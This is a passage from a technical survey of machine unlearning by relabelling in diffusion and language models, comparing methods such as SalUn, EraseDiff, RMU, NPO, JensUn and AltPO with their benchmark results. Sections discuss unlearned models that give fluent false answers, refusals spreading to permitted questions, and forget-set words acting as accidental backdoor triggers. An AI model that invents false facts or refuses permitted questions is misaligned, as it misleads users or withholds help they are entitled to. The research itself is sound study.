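*BARRIER* (Miksa, Krukowski and colleagues, 2026) uses the same forget term, and its model generated sharp cars when asked for aeroplanes. This suggests that the code used one fixed substitute class, although the paper describes the labels as random.

Fan and colleagues found that plain random labels made the model forget too much. It stopped generating aeroplanes, but its images of cars, birds and horses also got worse. A retrained model produced unrelated images for the label "aeroplane" and kept its quality on the other classes. SalUn, their method, applies the loss above but updates only the half of the weights with the largest gradients on the forget set. When they updated a random half instead, the model could produce noise for "aeroplane" and poor images for several other classes.

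This conflicts with the results on classifiers, where Habbati and colleagues found that choosing the weights by gradient made almost no difference. The evidence for generators is a set of sample pictures, so it is hard to tell how large or reliable the benefit is. Later methods also kept quality high using other-class labels without selecting weights this way, which suggests the selection is only one of several ways to prevent over-forgetting.

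### A surrogate distribution

In *Selective Amnesia*, Heng and Soh (2023) leave the forgotten label alone and replace its pictures. Their forget term is

E‖γ − f(u_y, c)‖²

where u_y is a noisy version of a picture y from a "surrogate" distribution. For CIFAR-10 they drew every pixel value of y uniformly between 0 and 1. This is a noise target that replaces only the clean picture, and the earlier calculation predicts that a diffusion model trained on such a target will generate static. Their model did return noise when asked for an aeroplane.

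They assume that the developer no longer has the training data, so the retain term uses pictures that the original model generated before unlearning. They also add a penalty for moving important parameters:

½ · λ · Σ sᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

Here θᵢ⁰ is the original value of parameter i, and sᵢ measures how sensitive the model's loss is to that parameter. Both ideas come from continual learning, where the aim is to teach a model new tasks without making it forget old ones.

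The table shows the results for different values of λ. FID covers the nine retained classes. The last column is the average probability of "aeroplane" that a classifier gave to the images Heng and Soh generated for that class.

| Setting | FID | Probability of aeroplane |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.67 | 97.9% |
| λ = 1 | 19.3 | 70.0% |
| λ = 10 | 9.08 | 15.6% |
| λ = 50 | 8.41 | 14.2% |
| λ = 100 | 8.33 | 23.5% |
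| λ = 10, no generated retain pictures | 126 | 73.7% |

The model forgot less and produced worse pictures with λ = 1 than with λ = 10, even though a weaker penalty should leave it freer to forget. Heng and Soh don't explain the weaker forgetting. The generated retain pictures mattered most, since FID rose to 126 without them.

At λ = 10 and above, FID was below the 9.46 of a model trained only on the nine retained classes. Heng and Soh attribute this to slight overfitting, because the pictures became more realistic but less varied. On STL10, another collection of small photographs, the probability of an aeroplane fell from 98.7% to 1.9%, while FID rose from 14.5 to 18.0.

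They also prove that training on a surrogate lowers the likelihood of the pictures to be forgotten. If the model fits the surrogate distribution q perfectly, the average log-likelihood of pictures from the original distribution p falls by KL(p‖q). The proof is sound, but it guarantees very little. If q consisted of 90% original pictures and 10% completely different ones, the fall would be log(1/0.9), or about 0.11 nats, and the model would still draw what it was meant to forget nine times in ten. How much the model forgets therefore depends on the choice of q.

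With text prompts, the surrogate can be more useful than noise. Heng and Soh had Stable Diffusion generate pictures for "a middle aged man", then trained it to produce similar pictures for prompts that named Brad Pitt. They did the same with "a middle aged woman" for Angelina Jolie. Across 1,000 test pictures for each actor, the average probability that a face detector assigned to the named actor fell from 0.61 to 0.08 for Pitt and from 0.74 to 0.08 for Jolie. The share of pictures without any face also fell, from about 11% to 5%, so the model still generated people.

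The averages don't show some failures. Most faces had very low probabilities but a few had high ones, so the standard deviation was more than twice the mean. Images of other celebrities with similar features also changed slightly, which Heng and Soh call "concept leakage".

### Changing the noise to predict

Wu, Le and colleagues (2024), in *EraseDiff*, leave both the picture and the label in place. They change the answer that the model must give, so the forget term is

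E‖γ̂ − f(u_z, c)‖²

The mixture u_z still contains the aeroplane and the Gaussian noise γ, but the target γ̂ is a separate draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The model can't predict γ̂, so its best output is the mean, 0.5 for every pixel value.

With the deterministic sampler used earlier, such a model would amplify its starting noise about tenfold, like one that always predicts 0, and would also shift every pixel value down by 5. Clipping the result to the pixel range of −1 to 1 would put about 65% of the values at the minimum and 28% at the maximum, so the picture would be dark, harsh static.

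EraseDiff also treats the forget and retain losses differently. Before each update, it takes a few trial steps on the forget loss alone to estimate how low that loss can go. It then updates the actual parameters using the retain gradient plus a multiple of the gradient of the gap between the current forget loss and that estimate. In a later version, the multiple follows the same formula as the multiplier m in Feng and colleagues' constrained method, so it drops to zero when the retain gradient already produces enough forgetting.

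Wu and colleagues also tested a version in which the target is the model's own prediction under another label, as in SalUn. The two versions differ only in the target, so this is a cleaner comparison of noise with a retained alternative than the image-to-image studies provide. The table gives their results for forgetting aeroplanes on CIFAR-10. Recall measures how much of the variety in real pictures the generated pictures cover.

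| Method | FID, other classes | Recall, other classes | Probability of aeroplane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.63 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| EraseDiff, another label | 8.66 | 0.77 | 0.24 |
| EraseDiff, uniform noise | 7.61 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| SalUn | 9.16 | 0.76 | 0.07 |
| Selective Amnesia | 8.19 | 0.75 | 0.06 |

The two targets produced almost the same amount of forgetting by this measure. Noise gave a lower FID but less variety. Without error bars, it is unclear whether either difference would recur in a second run.

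Very different pictures can also produce similar probabilities. With noise as the target, the classifier was close to guessing, as the entropy of its predictions was about 2.02 nats, against a maximum of 2.30 for ten equally likely classes. With another label as the target, the model should draw recognisable objects, so an average probability of 0.24 more likely means that some of them were still aeroplanes. A developer has to look at the pictures to tell which has happened.

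EraseDiff was the fastest of the three methods in this test, taking 12.7 minutes compared with 28.2 for SalUn and 140 for Selective Amnesia. These times exclude the preparatory calculations that SalUn and Selective Amnesia need.

### Mapping a concept to a broader one

In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) ask the developer to name an "anchor" concept to replace the forgotten one. The anchor is usually a broader category, such as "cat" for Grumpy Cat, a cat famous from internet memes, or "painting" for a Van Gogh painting. The researchers generate 1,000 pictures from 200 prompts about the anchor, then edit the prompts to name the forgotten concept. A prompt for a photo of a cat becomes one for a photo of Grumpy Cat, but the picture still shows an ordinary cat.

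They tried two forget terms on these pairs. The noise-based one trains the model to predict γ from the noisy cat under the Grumpy Cat prompt, which is the pairing that Fan and colleagues describe in their text. The model-based one uses the model's own prediction under the anchor prompt ĉ as the target:

E‖f(u_y, ĉ) − f(u_y, c)‖

Here u_y is a noisy picture of the anchor and c is the prompt for the forgotten concept. No gradient passes through the first prediction, so "cat" can't drift towards Grumpy Cat as the printed SalUn formula would allow. Because "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat", a retain term also trains the model on the anchor pictures with their original prompts.

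The model-based version learned faster and damaged related concepts less. This fits the earlier calculation, because the best prediction of γ is an average that f(u_y, ĉ) already approximates. Both terms therefore have roughly the same optimum, but the model-based target leaves out the random part of γ that no network can predict.

More recent figures from Miksa and colleagues show the same pattern for Flux.1 [dev], a newer text-to-image model, after attempts to remove nudity. A detector found 605 exposed body parts in the original model's pictures, 344 after model-based relabelling and 390 after noise-based relabelling.

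Kumari and colleagues also tested which pictures to use in the mixture. Using pictures of the forgotten concept, as in the printed SalUn formula, gave slightly worse results for characters such as Nemo and R2D2 and marginally better results for artists' styles. For some styles, this version could also suppress famous paintings that the standard version did not. The choice of picture therefore seems to matter less than the difference between the two SalUn descriptions might suggest, at least when the substitute is a single concept.

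Kumari and colleagues' experiments on memorised pictures come closest to the photographer's request. Stable Diffusion can return a near copy of a training picture when given its original caption. For each of eight such pictures, they had ChatGPT paraphrase the caption and checked how often each paraphrase still reproduced the picture. They added the three that did so most often to the prompts to forget and used the ten that did so least often as anchors. They then generated pictures from the anchors, discarded any copies, and trained the model to produce pictures like the remaining ones when given the prompts to forget. The share of near copies fell from 60.1% to 0.3% on average, and to 0% for the one caption that had always produced a near copy.

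Mapping works less reliably for a concept that many different prompts can evoke. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, Miksa and colleagues report 838 exposed body parts in images generated after unlearning with Kumari and colleagues' method, compared with 743 for the original model. Heng and Soh had similar trouble when they used "a person wearing clothes" as the surrogate for nudity. Many of the prompts that still produced nude images named artists or styles associated with nudity without mentioning it. These prompts are not in the forget set, so the relabelled pairs give the model little training in how to respond to them.

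### Random labels, gradient ascent and unconditional output

The methods above differ in their retain terms as well as their targets, so their scores can't show which target is best. Miksa and colleagues compared three forget terms while keeping the rest of the method the same. The first was the random-label term, and the second was gradient ascent on the ordinary loss. The third used the model's prediction with no label, f(u_z, ∅), as the target, which trains the model to treat the forgotten label as if no label were given.

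None of the three had a retain term. BARRIER instead limits how much selected layers can change. Before unlearning, it records the layers' inputs for forget-set pictures and finds the main directions in which these inputs vary. Along each direction, it marks the range containing the middle 90% of the values. During training, a penalty keeps each layer's output close to the original outside this range. Further penalties discourage changes to the average output and changes along all other directions. The model can then change most freely for inputs that resemble the forget set.

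The table gives the best result for each forget term from a search over settings on a CIFAR-10 diffusion model. Forgetting accuracy is the share of pictures generated for the forgotten class that a classifier does not assign to that class. Retained accuracy is the share of pictures generated for the other classes that the classifier labels correctly. The retrained model's results come from the paper's main results.

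| Forget term | Forgetting accuracy | Retained accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 95.20% | 98.62% | 12.02 |
| Gradient ascent | 100% | 99.00% | 20.32 |
| Unconditional output | 100% | 89.97% | 31.85 |
| Retrained model | 100% | 100% | 11.69 |

Random labels kept the best image quality but left almost 5% of the forgotten images recognisable. Miksa and colleagues chose them for their main experiments as the most balanced option. The comparison would be fairer at equal levels of forgetting, because a model that forgets less usually has to change less. With part of the penalty removed, random labels raised forgetting to 99.0% and FID to 17.76. This FID is still better than that of gradient ascent, but by a much smaller margin.

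Gradient ascent did better here than its reputation suggests. In Wu and colleagues' test, it had no protection for the other classes, and FID rose to 76.73 while the classifier still gave aeroplanes a probability of 0.61. How a method protects the other classes may therefore matter as much as its forget term.

Using unconditional output as the target gave 100% forgetting accuracy and the worst FID in the table, which suggests that training damaged the output instead of reaching the target. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each of its ten classes, so a model that matched its unconditional output exactly would still generate an aeroplane about one time in ten, and its forgetting accuracy should be about 90%.

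In the same paper, SalUn has a forgetting accuracy of 99.20% and an FID of 11.21, both better than BARRIER's random labels. Its listed retained accuracy is only 14.22%, barely above chance. A model can combine a good FID with low retained accuracy because FID doesn't measure whether each picture matches its label. But the 14.22% figure comes from an earlier paper on a competing method, and three versions of that method also score between 14.6% and 14.9%. Such similar scores for different methods could come from a measurement error, and SalUn's own sample pictures show no such collapse.

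The results are clearer on Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised ImageNet classes. The table gives averages over ten runs on Stable Diffusion 1.4, each removing one class.

| Method | Forgetting accuracy | FID, other classes |
|---|---|---|
| EraseDiff | 99.91% | 1.11 |
| SalUn | 99.82% | 1.22 |
| BARRIER, random labels | 79.60% | 9.14 |

BARRIER removed churches, French horns and garbage trucks completely, but only 33% of its pictures for "chain saw" counted as forgotten. Miksa and colleagues attribute this spread to overlap between classes, because the penalty leaves little room to change a class that shares its main directions with others. BARRIER uses retained pictures only before unlearning, to set the limits of its penalty. SalUn and EraseDiff train on retained pictures during unlearning, and this ordinary retain term worked much better on this task.

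### Choosing the substitute

Researchers have often chosen the substitute concept for convenience. Wu and colleagues replaced nudity with "a photo of pokemon", and many methods map every forgotten concept to an empty prompt. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, tested how much the choice matters.

They chose 25 ImageNet concepts in five groups: dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. Before and after erasing a concept from Stable Diffusion, they generated 500 pictures of each of the 25 and calculated the share for which a classifier's top five guesses included the correct concept. They measured the damage to each concept by the fall in this share.

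When Bui and colleagues used an empty prompt as the substitute, erasing a concept mostly damaged related concepts. After they erased "English springer", a breed of spaniel, the model could no longer draw one and became worse at drawing other dogs, but its vehicles and buildings hardly changed. Erasing one concept could harm another more than the reverse. The model got worse at drawing oboes and bell cotes, which are small shelters for church bells, whichever concept they erased. The original model had drawn these two correctly only about 60% of the time, which suggests that weakly learned concepts are the easiest to damage.

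They then erased one concept from each group with seven different substitutes. The table summarises the results.

| Substitute for "English springer" | Forgetting | Damage to other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| A synonym | Weakest | Least |
| A close relative, such as "Clumber spaniel" | Effective | Least among effective substitutes |
| An unrelated concept | Effective | Similar to an empty prompt |
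| An empty prompt | Effective | Mostly to other dogs |

A close relative was the best choice in all five groups, probably because drawing one spaniel instead of another requires only a small change to the model, which disturbs fewer of the parameters it uses for all dogs. A synonym requires even less change, but the model then keeps drawing the same thing.

Kumari and colleagues found their method less sensitive to the choice of substitute. Grumpy Cat disappeared whether they used "British Shorthair cat" or "Felidae", the whole cat family, though both are fairly close to the original. *Unmasking the Veil* (2024), a study of the same method, reports that it removed concepts less well when the substitutes were distant. In experiments by Bui and colleagues, distant substitutes still removed the concept but damaged neighbouring ones. The two studies found different problems with distant substitutes,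 but the results of both support choosing one close to the forgotten concept.

Choosing one by hand is slow when the list of concepts is long, so Bui and colleagues automated the search in a method called Adaptive Guided Erasure. For each forgotten concept c, it looks for the substitute ĉ that maximises

‖f(u, c) − f₀(u, ĉ)‖² + λ · ‖f(u, ĉ) − f₀(u, ĉ)‖²

where f₀ is the original model. It then trains the new model f to make the same quantity small, and repeats both steps. The first part is large when the substitute differs from the forgotten concept, which rules out synonyms. The second is large when unlearning has disturbed the substitute, which tends to happen to close relatives. ĉ can also be a weighted mixture of several concepts.

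The two parts conflict because the first is largest for concepts unrelated to the forgotten one, so the value of λ determines how close the substitute is to the forgotten concept. For "nudity", the search passed through "model", "drawing" and "toy", which are not obviously close to it.

The method still worked well when Bui and colleagues erased five of the ten Imagenette classes at once. A classifier had the erased class among its top five predictions for only 4.3% of the images generated for those classes. It recognised the other five classes in 95.6% of their images, compared with 97.6% for the original model. Kumari and colleagues' method reduced the figure for erased classes slightly further, to 3.2%, but recognition of the other classes fell to 66.5%. The two methods differ in more than their substitutes, so the test of seven substitutes is better evidence that the choice of substitute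 matters.

The least damaging substitute may still be unacceptable. As with retained photographs, replacing one actor or living artist with another only moves the problem to someone else. Heng and Soh's substitute, "middle aged man", avoids this because it doesn't name a specific person.

A broad category has a different weakness, since it includes the thing the model should forget. If one in fifty dogs the model generates is an English springer, then after mapping "English springer" to "dog", about one in fifty pictures generated for "English springer" would still show the breed. This may not matter for a common breed, but it would for a memorised photograph, so Kumari and colleagues had to remove the copies from their anchor pictures before training on them.

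## Replaced answers in language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To make it forget a fact, a developer can keep the question and replace the answer. Random tokens, unrelated answers and random internal activations correspond to noise targets, while plausible alternatives, generic rewrites and refusals correspond to retained-sample targets. Most of the experiments use models from 2023 and 2024 with at most 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

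### One question, seven targets

Write x for the question and ŷ for the replacement answer. The forget term is

E[ −Σₜ log p(ŷₜ | x, ŷ₁ … ŷₜ₋₁) ]

At each position t, the model receives the question and the earlier tokens of the replacement answer, and the loss is high if the model gives the replacement's next token a low probability. The retain term either applies the same loss to the true answers to retained questions or keeps the model's predictions close to the original model's.

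Suppose a model has learned to answer a question about an invented novelist, "Where does Ilse Marden live?", with "Ilse Marden lives in Trieste". The table shows what the model would learn from each target.

| Target | What the model learns to answer |
|---|---|
| Fresh random tokens | Gibberish |
| Answers to unrelated retained questions | A fluent answer to some other question |
| Random activations | Hard to predict: invented facts or broken text |
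| "Ilse Marden lives in Graz" | Graz, almost always |
| The same sentence with five different towns | Each town about one time in five |
| "Ilse Marden lives in a European city" | The same vague answer |
| "I don't know" | A refusal |

Apart from the random activations, these results follow from the rule that a model trained with cross-entropy learns the frequencies of its targets. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so when the targets are random tokens, its best prediction gives each token a probability of 1/32,000. Unrelated answers stay coherent because the model predicts each token from the earlier ones, so if it starts a sentence about photosynthesis, it will continue with photosynthesis.

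The targets also change the probabilities of different tokens. Suppose the model gives Trieste a probability of 0.9 and Graz 0.001 after "Ilse Marden lives in". If the target is Graz, nearly all the loss comes from that word, and raising its probability to 0.95 leaves at most 0.05 for Trieste. If the target is "I don't know", training mainly changes how the answer begins. It doesn't train the model on what follows "Ilse Marden lives in", so a user who supplies those words might still get Trieste.

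Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich introduced generic rewrites in 2023 to make a model forget the Harry Potter books. They replaced distinctive words with common ones, using substitutions from GPT-4 and the scores of a copy of the model trained further on the books. For Marden, the label Trieste might become London, a likely guess for someone who knows nothing about her.

### Random activations

RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, needs no replacement text. Nathaniel Li and others introduced it in 2024 together with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and cyber threats. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, give its loss as

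L = E‖h(z) − c·u‖² + w·E‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

where z is forget-set text and x is retained text. The model's activations at one layer are h, and those of the original model are h₀. The vector u is a random direction of length 1, c sets the length of the target, and w is a weight on the retain term. For the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr, Dang and colleagues used layer 7, c = 6.5 and w = 1,200.

RMU resembles the Random Encoder baseline for images, but it chooses u once and keeps it, so the model can move towards a single target. As with that baseline, the effect on the output is hard to predict. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an RMU model invented a description when asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of cardiovascular risks.

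### Relabelling against gradient ascent and preference methods

The usual rivals to relabelling are gradient ascent and a gentler variant from 2024, negative preference optimization (NPO). If r is the new probability of the original answer divided by its old one, the NPO loss is

(2/β) · log(1 + r^β)

This loss approaches 0 as r falls, so it has a lower limit, unlike the loss in gradient ascent. The push against the original answer also weakens as r falls. With β = 0.1, a common setting, it falls to 18% of its initial strength once the answer is ten billion times less likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adds a preferred answer, such as a refusal, and raises its probability relative to the original's.

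In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) compared several of these methods with a refusal target. They made Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct forget the answers to 100 questions about little-known historical topics, such as the Cod Wars. Their method, JensUn, uses "No idea" as the target, repeated to the length of the original answer.

JensUn replaces cross-entropy with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which has a much smaller gradient at the start of training, when the target token is unlikely. If the model gives the target token a probability of q, the total size of the gradient on its output scores is 2(1 − q) for cross-entropy and q(1 − q)·log((1 + q)/q) for the Jensen–Shannon divergence. At q = 0.001, these are 1.998 and 0.007. The retain term has no gradient at the start, so cross-entropy makes large changes before the retain term begins to oppose them.

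In the table, a question counts as remembered if the model answers any of its paraphrases correctly. The win rate compares the model's general answers with those of the original model, and 0.5 means equal quality.

| Method | Forget-set accuracy | Retain-set accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.0% | 60.1% | 0.50 |
| Gradient ascent | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 2.0% | 46.8% | 0.22 |
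| NPO | 6.0% | 44.8% | 0.27 |
| RMU | 12.0% | 59.1% | 0.37 |
| Refusal target, apparently with cross-entropy | 1.0% | 51.3% | 0.36 |
| JensUn | 0% | 56.0% | 0.48 |

JensUn had the best balance here, but it reduced retain-set accuracy more on RWKU, a benchmark about famous people. With the model Phi-3 Mini, it lowered accuracy on forget-set questions from 78.6% to 6.1%, but also lowered retain-set accuracy from 60.8% to 42.4%. NPO lowered forget-set accuracy only to 50.4%. Ordinary fine-tuning on refusals kept retain-set accuracy at 59.2% but caused little forgetting, with forget-set accuracy still at 74.8%. A refusal target can therefore produce very different amounts of forgetting depending on the loss and the training data.

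*ReLearn* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested vague replacement answers. A language model rephrases each question in four ways, writes relevant but uninformative answers, and checks them for private details. The pipeline then trains with cross-entropy on these questions and answers, mixed with general questions and the retain set.

The experiments used Llama-2-7b-chat and TOFU, a 2024 benchmark by Pratyush Maini and colleagues with 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors. The model learns about these authors only through fine-tuning, so researchers can easily produce a retrained model for comparison. When the model had to forget 10% of the authors, it forgot 81% of the tested answers and retained 98% of the others with ReLearn. With NPO and a retain term, it forgot 100% and retained 54%, and with gradient ascent and the same term, it forgot 100% and retained 22%.

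These forgetting rates favour broken models, because any answer without the key names and facts counts as forgotten, even gibberish. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4o rated the relevance of answers to forget-set questions at 3.55 for ReLearn, 1.04 for NPO and 1.00 for gradient ascent. ReLearn also trains on general questions and uses two retain losses to each baseline's one, so the vague answers may not explain the whole difference.

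### Whether a new answer displaces the old one

Training a model on a new answer may change what it writes but leave the old answer more likely than it would be after retraining. Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024) tested this on TOFU with Llama 2 in *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*. They had the model write five plausible false answers to each forget-set question. Their method, AltPO, uses DPO to make these answers more probable and the original answer less probable. They also tried training on the new answers alone.

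TOFU's forget quality score compares how strongly the unlearned and retrained models favour true answers over false ones. The score is the p-value of a statistical test, and above 0.05 the test finds no significant difference between the models. It was 0.74 for AltPO and 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ for training on the new answers alone, compared with 2.2 × 10⁻²⁰ for the original model. Utility on other questions was 0.62 and 0.63 respectively, compared with 0.62 for the original model.

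With 400 questions, the p-values correspond to a maximum gap between the two models' cumulative score distributions of roughly 0.34 before unlearning, 0.29 after relabelling with new answers alone, and 0.05 after AltPO. Relabelling alone therefore closed only a small part of the gap. This need not contradict the ReLearn results, which measure what the model writes rather than the probability it gives to the true answer.

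*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger TOFU comparison in which each method had 27 tuning trials. A higher forgetting score means less knowledge remains, but the goal is to match the retrained model. The privacy score uses membership inference attacks.

| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| "I don't know", cross-entropy | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 |
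| "I don't know", DPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| SimNPO, a simplified NPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 |

Models trained with cross-entropy to give refusals forgot too little, as the Marden example would suggest, while those trained with AltPO, NPO or refusal-based DPO forgot too much. The tuning may have encouraged this, because Dorna and colleagues chose settings by forgetting and utility, not by the privacy score. On this benchmark, SimNPO, which uses no replacement answer, came closest to the retrained model.

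Replacing answers with refusals may produce more forgetting when combined with another method. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) reports that adding attention smoothing to a refusal baseline on TOFU raised its forgetting score from 61.27 to above 80 and its utility from 74.24 to above 75.

### Fluent false answers

A model trained to place Marden in Graz gives no sign that its answer is wrong. Gu and colleagues consider such substitutes dishonest and argue that they mislead users more than an admission of uncertainty would. If Marden were real, the company would have replaced a fact about her with a false claim.

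Training on several false answers should make the model less certain of each. In the AltPO experiments, the average probability the model gave its own answers fell from 0.87 with one alternative answer to 0.78 with five and 0.65 with ten. Mekala and colleagues suggest that a separate filter could then block low-confidence answers.

The retrained model had an average confidence of 0.89, even though it had never seen these authors. A developer who wants to match a retrained model would accept fluent made-up answers, while one who wants an honest model would not. Mekala and colleagues leave this choice to the developer.

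False answers also make tests based on shared words unreliable. "Ilse Marden lives in Graz" shares four of its five words with the original answer. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) found that a wrong-answer method had a high overlap score for this reason, even though the method protected private facts. Another method, which led the model to refuse 92.72% of questions, had the lowest overlap.

### Refusals that spread to permitted questions

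Refusals avoid inventing facts, but a model trained to give them can also start refusing questions about retained data. "Where does Ilse Marden live?" differs from the same question about a retained novelist only in the name, so training that makes "I don't know" more likely for one tends to make it more likely for the other. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) calls this excessive ignorance and argues that the usual retain terms don't prevent it.

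This problem was rare in the JensUn experiments, where 4.2% of 4,000 answers to related retained questions were refusals or broken text. Singh and colleagues trained the model to match the original model's whole probability distribution on the retain set, which may have helped.

The model can also generate both kinds of target, much as in teacher-guided unlearning for speech. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) applies this approach to models that handle images and text. The method instructs a frozen teacher to abstain on forget-set questions and gives it the correct answers to retained ones. The model being trained writes its own answers to the retained questions, and training brings its prediction at each token closer to the teacher's. Retained examples outnumber forget-set ones to keep the model from refusing questions in general.

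The wording of the refusal also matters. TOFU includes 100 refusal sentences to use as targets. One, listed in *LLM Unlearning using Gradient Ratio-Based Influence Estimation and Noise Injection* (2025), is "That hasn't been included in my training data", which would be false for a model that had trained on the answer. For models that reason before answering, *R-TOFU* (2025) found that a chain of reasoning ending in uncertainty worked best, with an average score of 0.60, compared with 0.56 for replacing only the final answer and 0.48 for a flat refusal within the reasoning.

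Some unlearned models that appear to refuse a question are only choosing an answer by its position. Gu and colleagues added "I don't know" as an option to multiple-choice questions, then replaced its text with an irrelevant sentence about the weather in California. Models unlearned by gradient ascent often chose that option with either text. Gu and colleagues' own method, ReVa, starts from an RMU model and trains its activations towards a direction associated with refusal. Its rate of refusals that persisted after a follow-up question was nearly twice that of the second-best method.

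### Forget-set words as accidental triggers

A word from the forget set can also disrupt a model's answer to a harmless question. Dang and colleagues made Zephyr forget the WMDP material on biology and cybersecurity, then tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They replaced one wrong option in each question with "SARS-CoV-2", a common term in the forget set. This should have made most questions easier, since a virus is rarely the answer to, for example, an anatomy question.

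On average, accuracy was 23.3% lower than the original model's for RMU and two variants, and about 43% lower for six methods based on NPO, SimNPO or DPO with refusals. Phrases more typical of their forget-set documents reduced accuracy more.

Dang and colleagues explain this as an accidental backdoor. A deliberate backdoor attack adds training examples that link a trigger word to a chosen output. RMU similarly links forget-set text to the activation c·u. The retain term pulls the activations of ordinary words back towards their original values, but it probably has less effect on words that rarely appear in the retain set, so those words can act as triggers. Consistent with this, a larger c made RMU and one of its variants less accurate on the altered questions.

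Their remedy, Random Noise Augmentation, changes the retain term. At each step, the developer runs the original model on retained text, adds a little Gaussian noise to its activations at one layer, and uses the resulting activations or output scores as the retain target. This needs no extra passes through the model. Random Noise Augmentation recovered an average of 66.3% of the lost accuracy for RMU and its variants, and 51.7% for the other six methods.

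The table shows a harder test with two-word phrases from the forget set. KL and MSE are different retain losses. Random guessing scores 25%, and lower WMDP accuracy means more forgetting.

| Method | Altered MMLU, before | Altered MMLU, with noise | WMDP, before | WMDP, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 52.7% | 52.1% | 28.7% | 28.7% |
| Adaptive RMU | 49.3% | 54.7% | 28.6% | 30.0% |
| NPO with KL | 25.2% | 48.1% | 27.2% | 27.7% |
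| NPO with MSE | 44.3% | 47.7% | 26.2% | 28.0% |
| DPO with MSE | 27.4% | 52.0% | 26.0% | 28.9% |

The noise brought the accuracy of NPO with KL back up from chance to nearly 50%, and accuracy on unaltered MMLU questions changed by at most half a point in this test. But it did not help RMU, and WMDP accuracy rose slightly for most methods, which means they forgot a little less.

RMU did not benefit from the noise, possibly because its retain term uses squared error on activations, so fresh zero-mean noise doesn't change the optimum. In the NPO and DPO methods, the noise passes through later layers before it reaches the retain target, which can change the average. But Adaptive RMU did improve with the same kind of retain term, so this can't be the whole explanation.

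The theoretical support is also weaker than Dang and colleagues suggest. They say that the remedy cancels a trigger's effect "with high probability", but by their formula that probability is below one half however strong the noise is. It is 35% if the noise is as strong as the trigger's disturbance and the relevant gradients are equal. The proof also assumes that the finished model's activations contain random noise, although the developer adds noise only during training.

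## Whether the data is forgotten or only the output changed

Most of the results so far describe what a model produces after unlearning. If a masked autoencoder fills the gap in the photographer's garden picture with grey, it has stopped restoring the picture, which is enough if she asked for suppression. But if she asked for removal, the grey patch suggests that something went wrong, because a model that had never seen her picture would probably have filled the gap with something plausible.

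### The objection to noise

Varshney and Torra direct this objection at Li and colleagues and at Feng and colleagues, who both use noise to define what the model should produce for the forget set. A formal definition makes the objection exact. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, set out the usual definition of approximate unlearning. For every set O of possible models, it requires

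Pr[unlearned model in O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model in O] + δ

and the same inequality with the two models exchanged. When ε and δ are both close to 0, someone who inspects the model can hardly tell whether the developer unlearned the data or retrained without it.

If O contains every model that returns static for the garden's border, and training on noise targets succeeds, the left side is close to 1. If a retrained model had a one-in-a-million chance of returning static, the inequality would need e^ε to be about a million or δ to be about 1, and δ = 1 allows any model. A model that returns static more reliably is therefore further from meeting this definition.

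### The missing target

Showing that static is the wrong output is easier than finding the right one. The right output is what a retrained model would produce, but a developer who unlearns to avoid retraining doesn't have that model. Georgiev and colleagues call this the missing-targets problem and describe it for gradient ascent, which raises the loss on every forget-set example. The loss should rise only to the level it would have in a retrained model, but that level differs between examples and the developer doesn't know it.

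Suppose a masked autoencoder restores the garden with a squared error of 0.1 per pixel, where pixel variance is 1, and a retrained model would have an error of 0.6. Gradient ascent raises the error past 0.6 with no signal to stop. Training with a noise target converges, but to a grey output with an error of about 1. If the retain set contains another photograph of the same garden, the retrained model's error might be only 0.15, and both methods would overshoot by even more.

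For some examples in the forget set, the loss should hardly rise. In an online article about the same work, Georgiev, Park and colleagues consider a language model that has to unlearn the Harry Potter books. One sentence in the books describes a man making telephone calls and shouting. Many other texts contain similar sentences, so a model that had never read Harry Potter might still complete it. Retraining can also raise the loss on retained examples that resemble something in the forget set.

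Georgiev and colleagues illustrate the problem with SCRUB, an existing method that raises the loss on the forget set while protecting performance on the retain set. The model's behaviour on individual pictures came close to the retrained model's at different times, and for many pictures it then moved past that point, so no single stopping time suited all of them.

### Estimating the retrained model's output

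Their solution is itself a form of relabelling, in which the new target is an estimate of the retrained model's output. The estimate comes from a datamodel, which predicts how a model's output on one input would change if its training data changed.

For an input x, a linear datamodel gives each training example i a weight βᵢ(x). To find the weights, the developer trains many models on random subsets of the data and records each model's output on x. A regression then estimates how much the presence of each example changes that output. The predicted output after deleting the forget set is

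h(x) = f(x) − Σ βᵢ(x)

where f(x) is the original model's output and the sum runs over the forget set.

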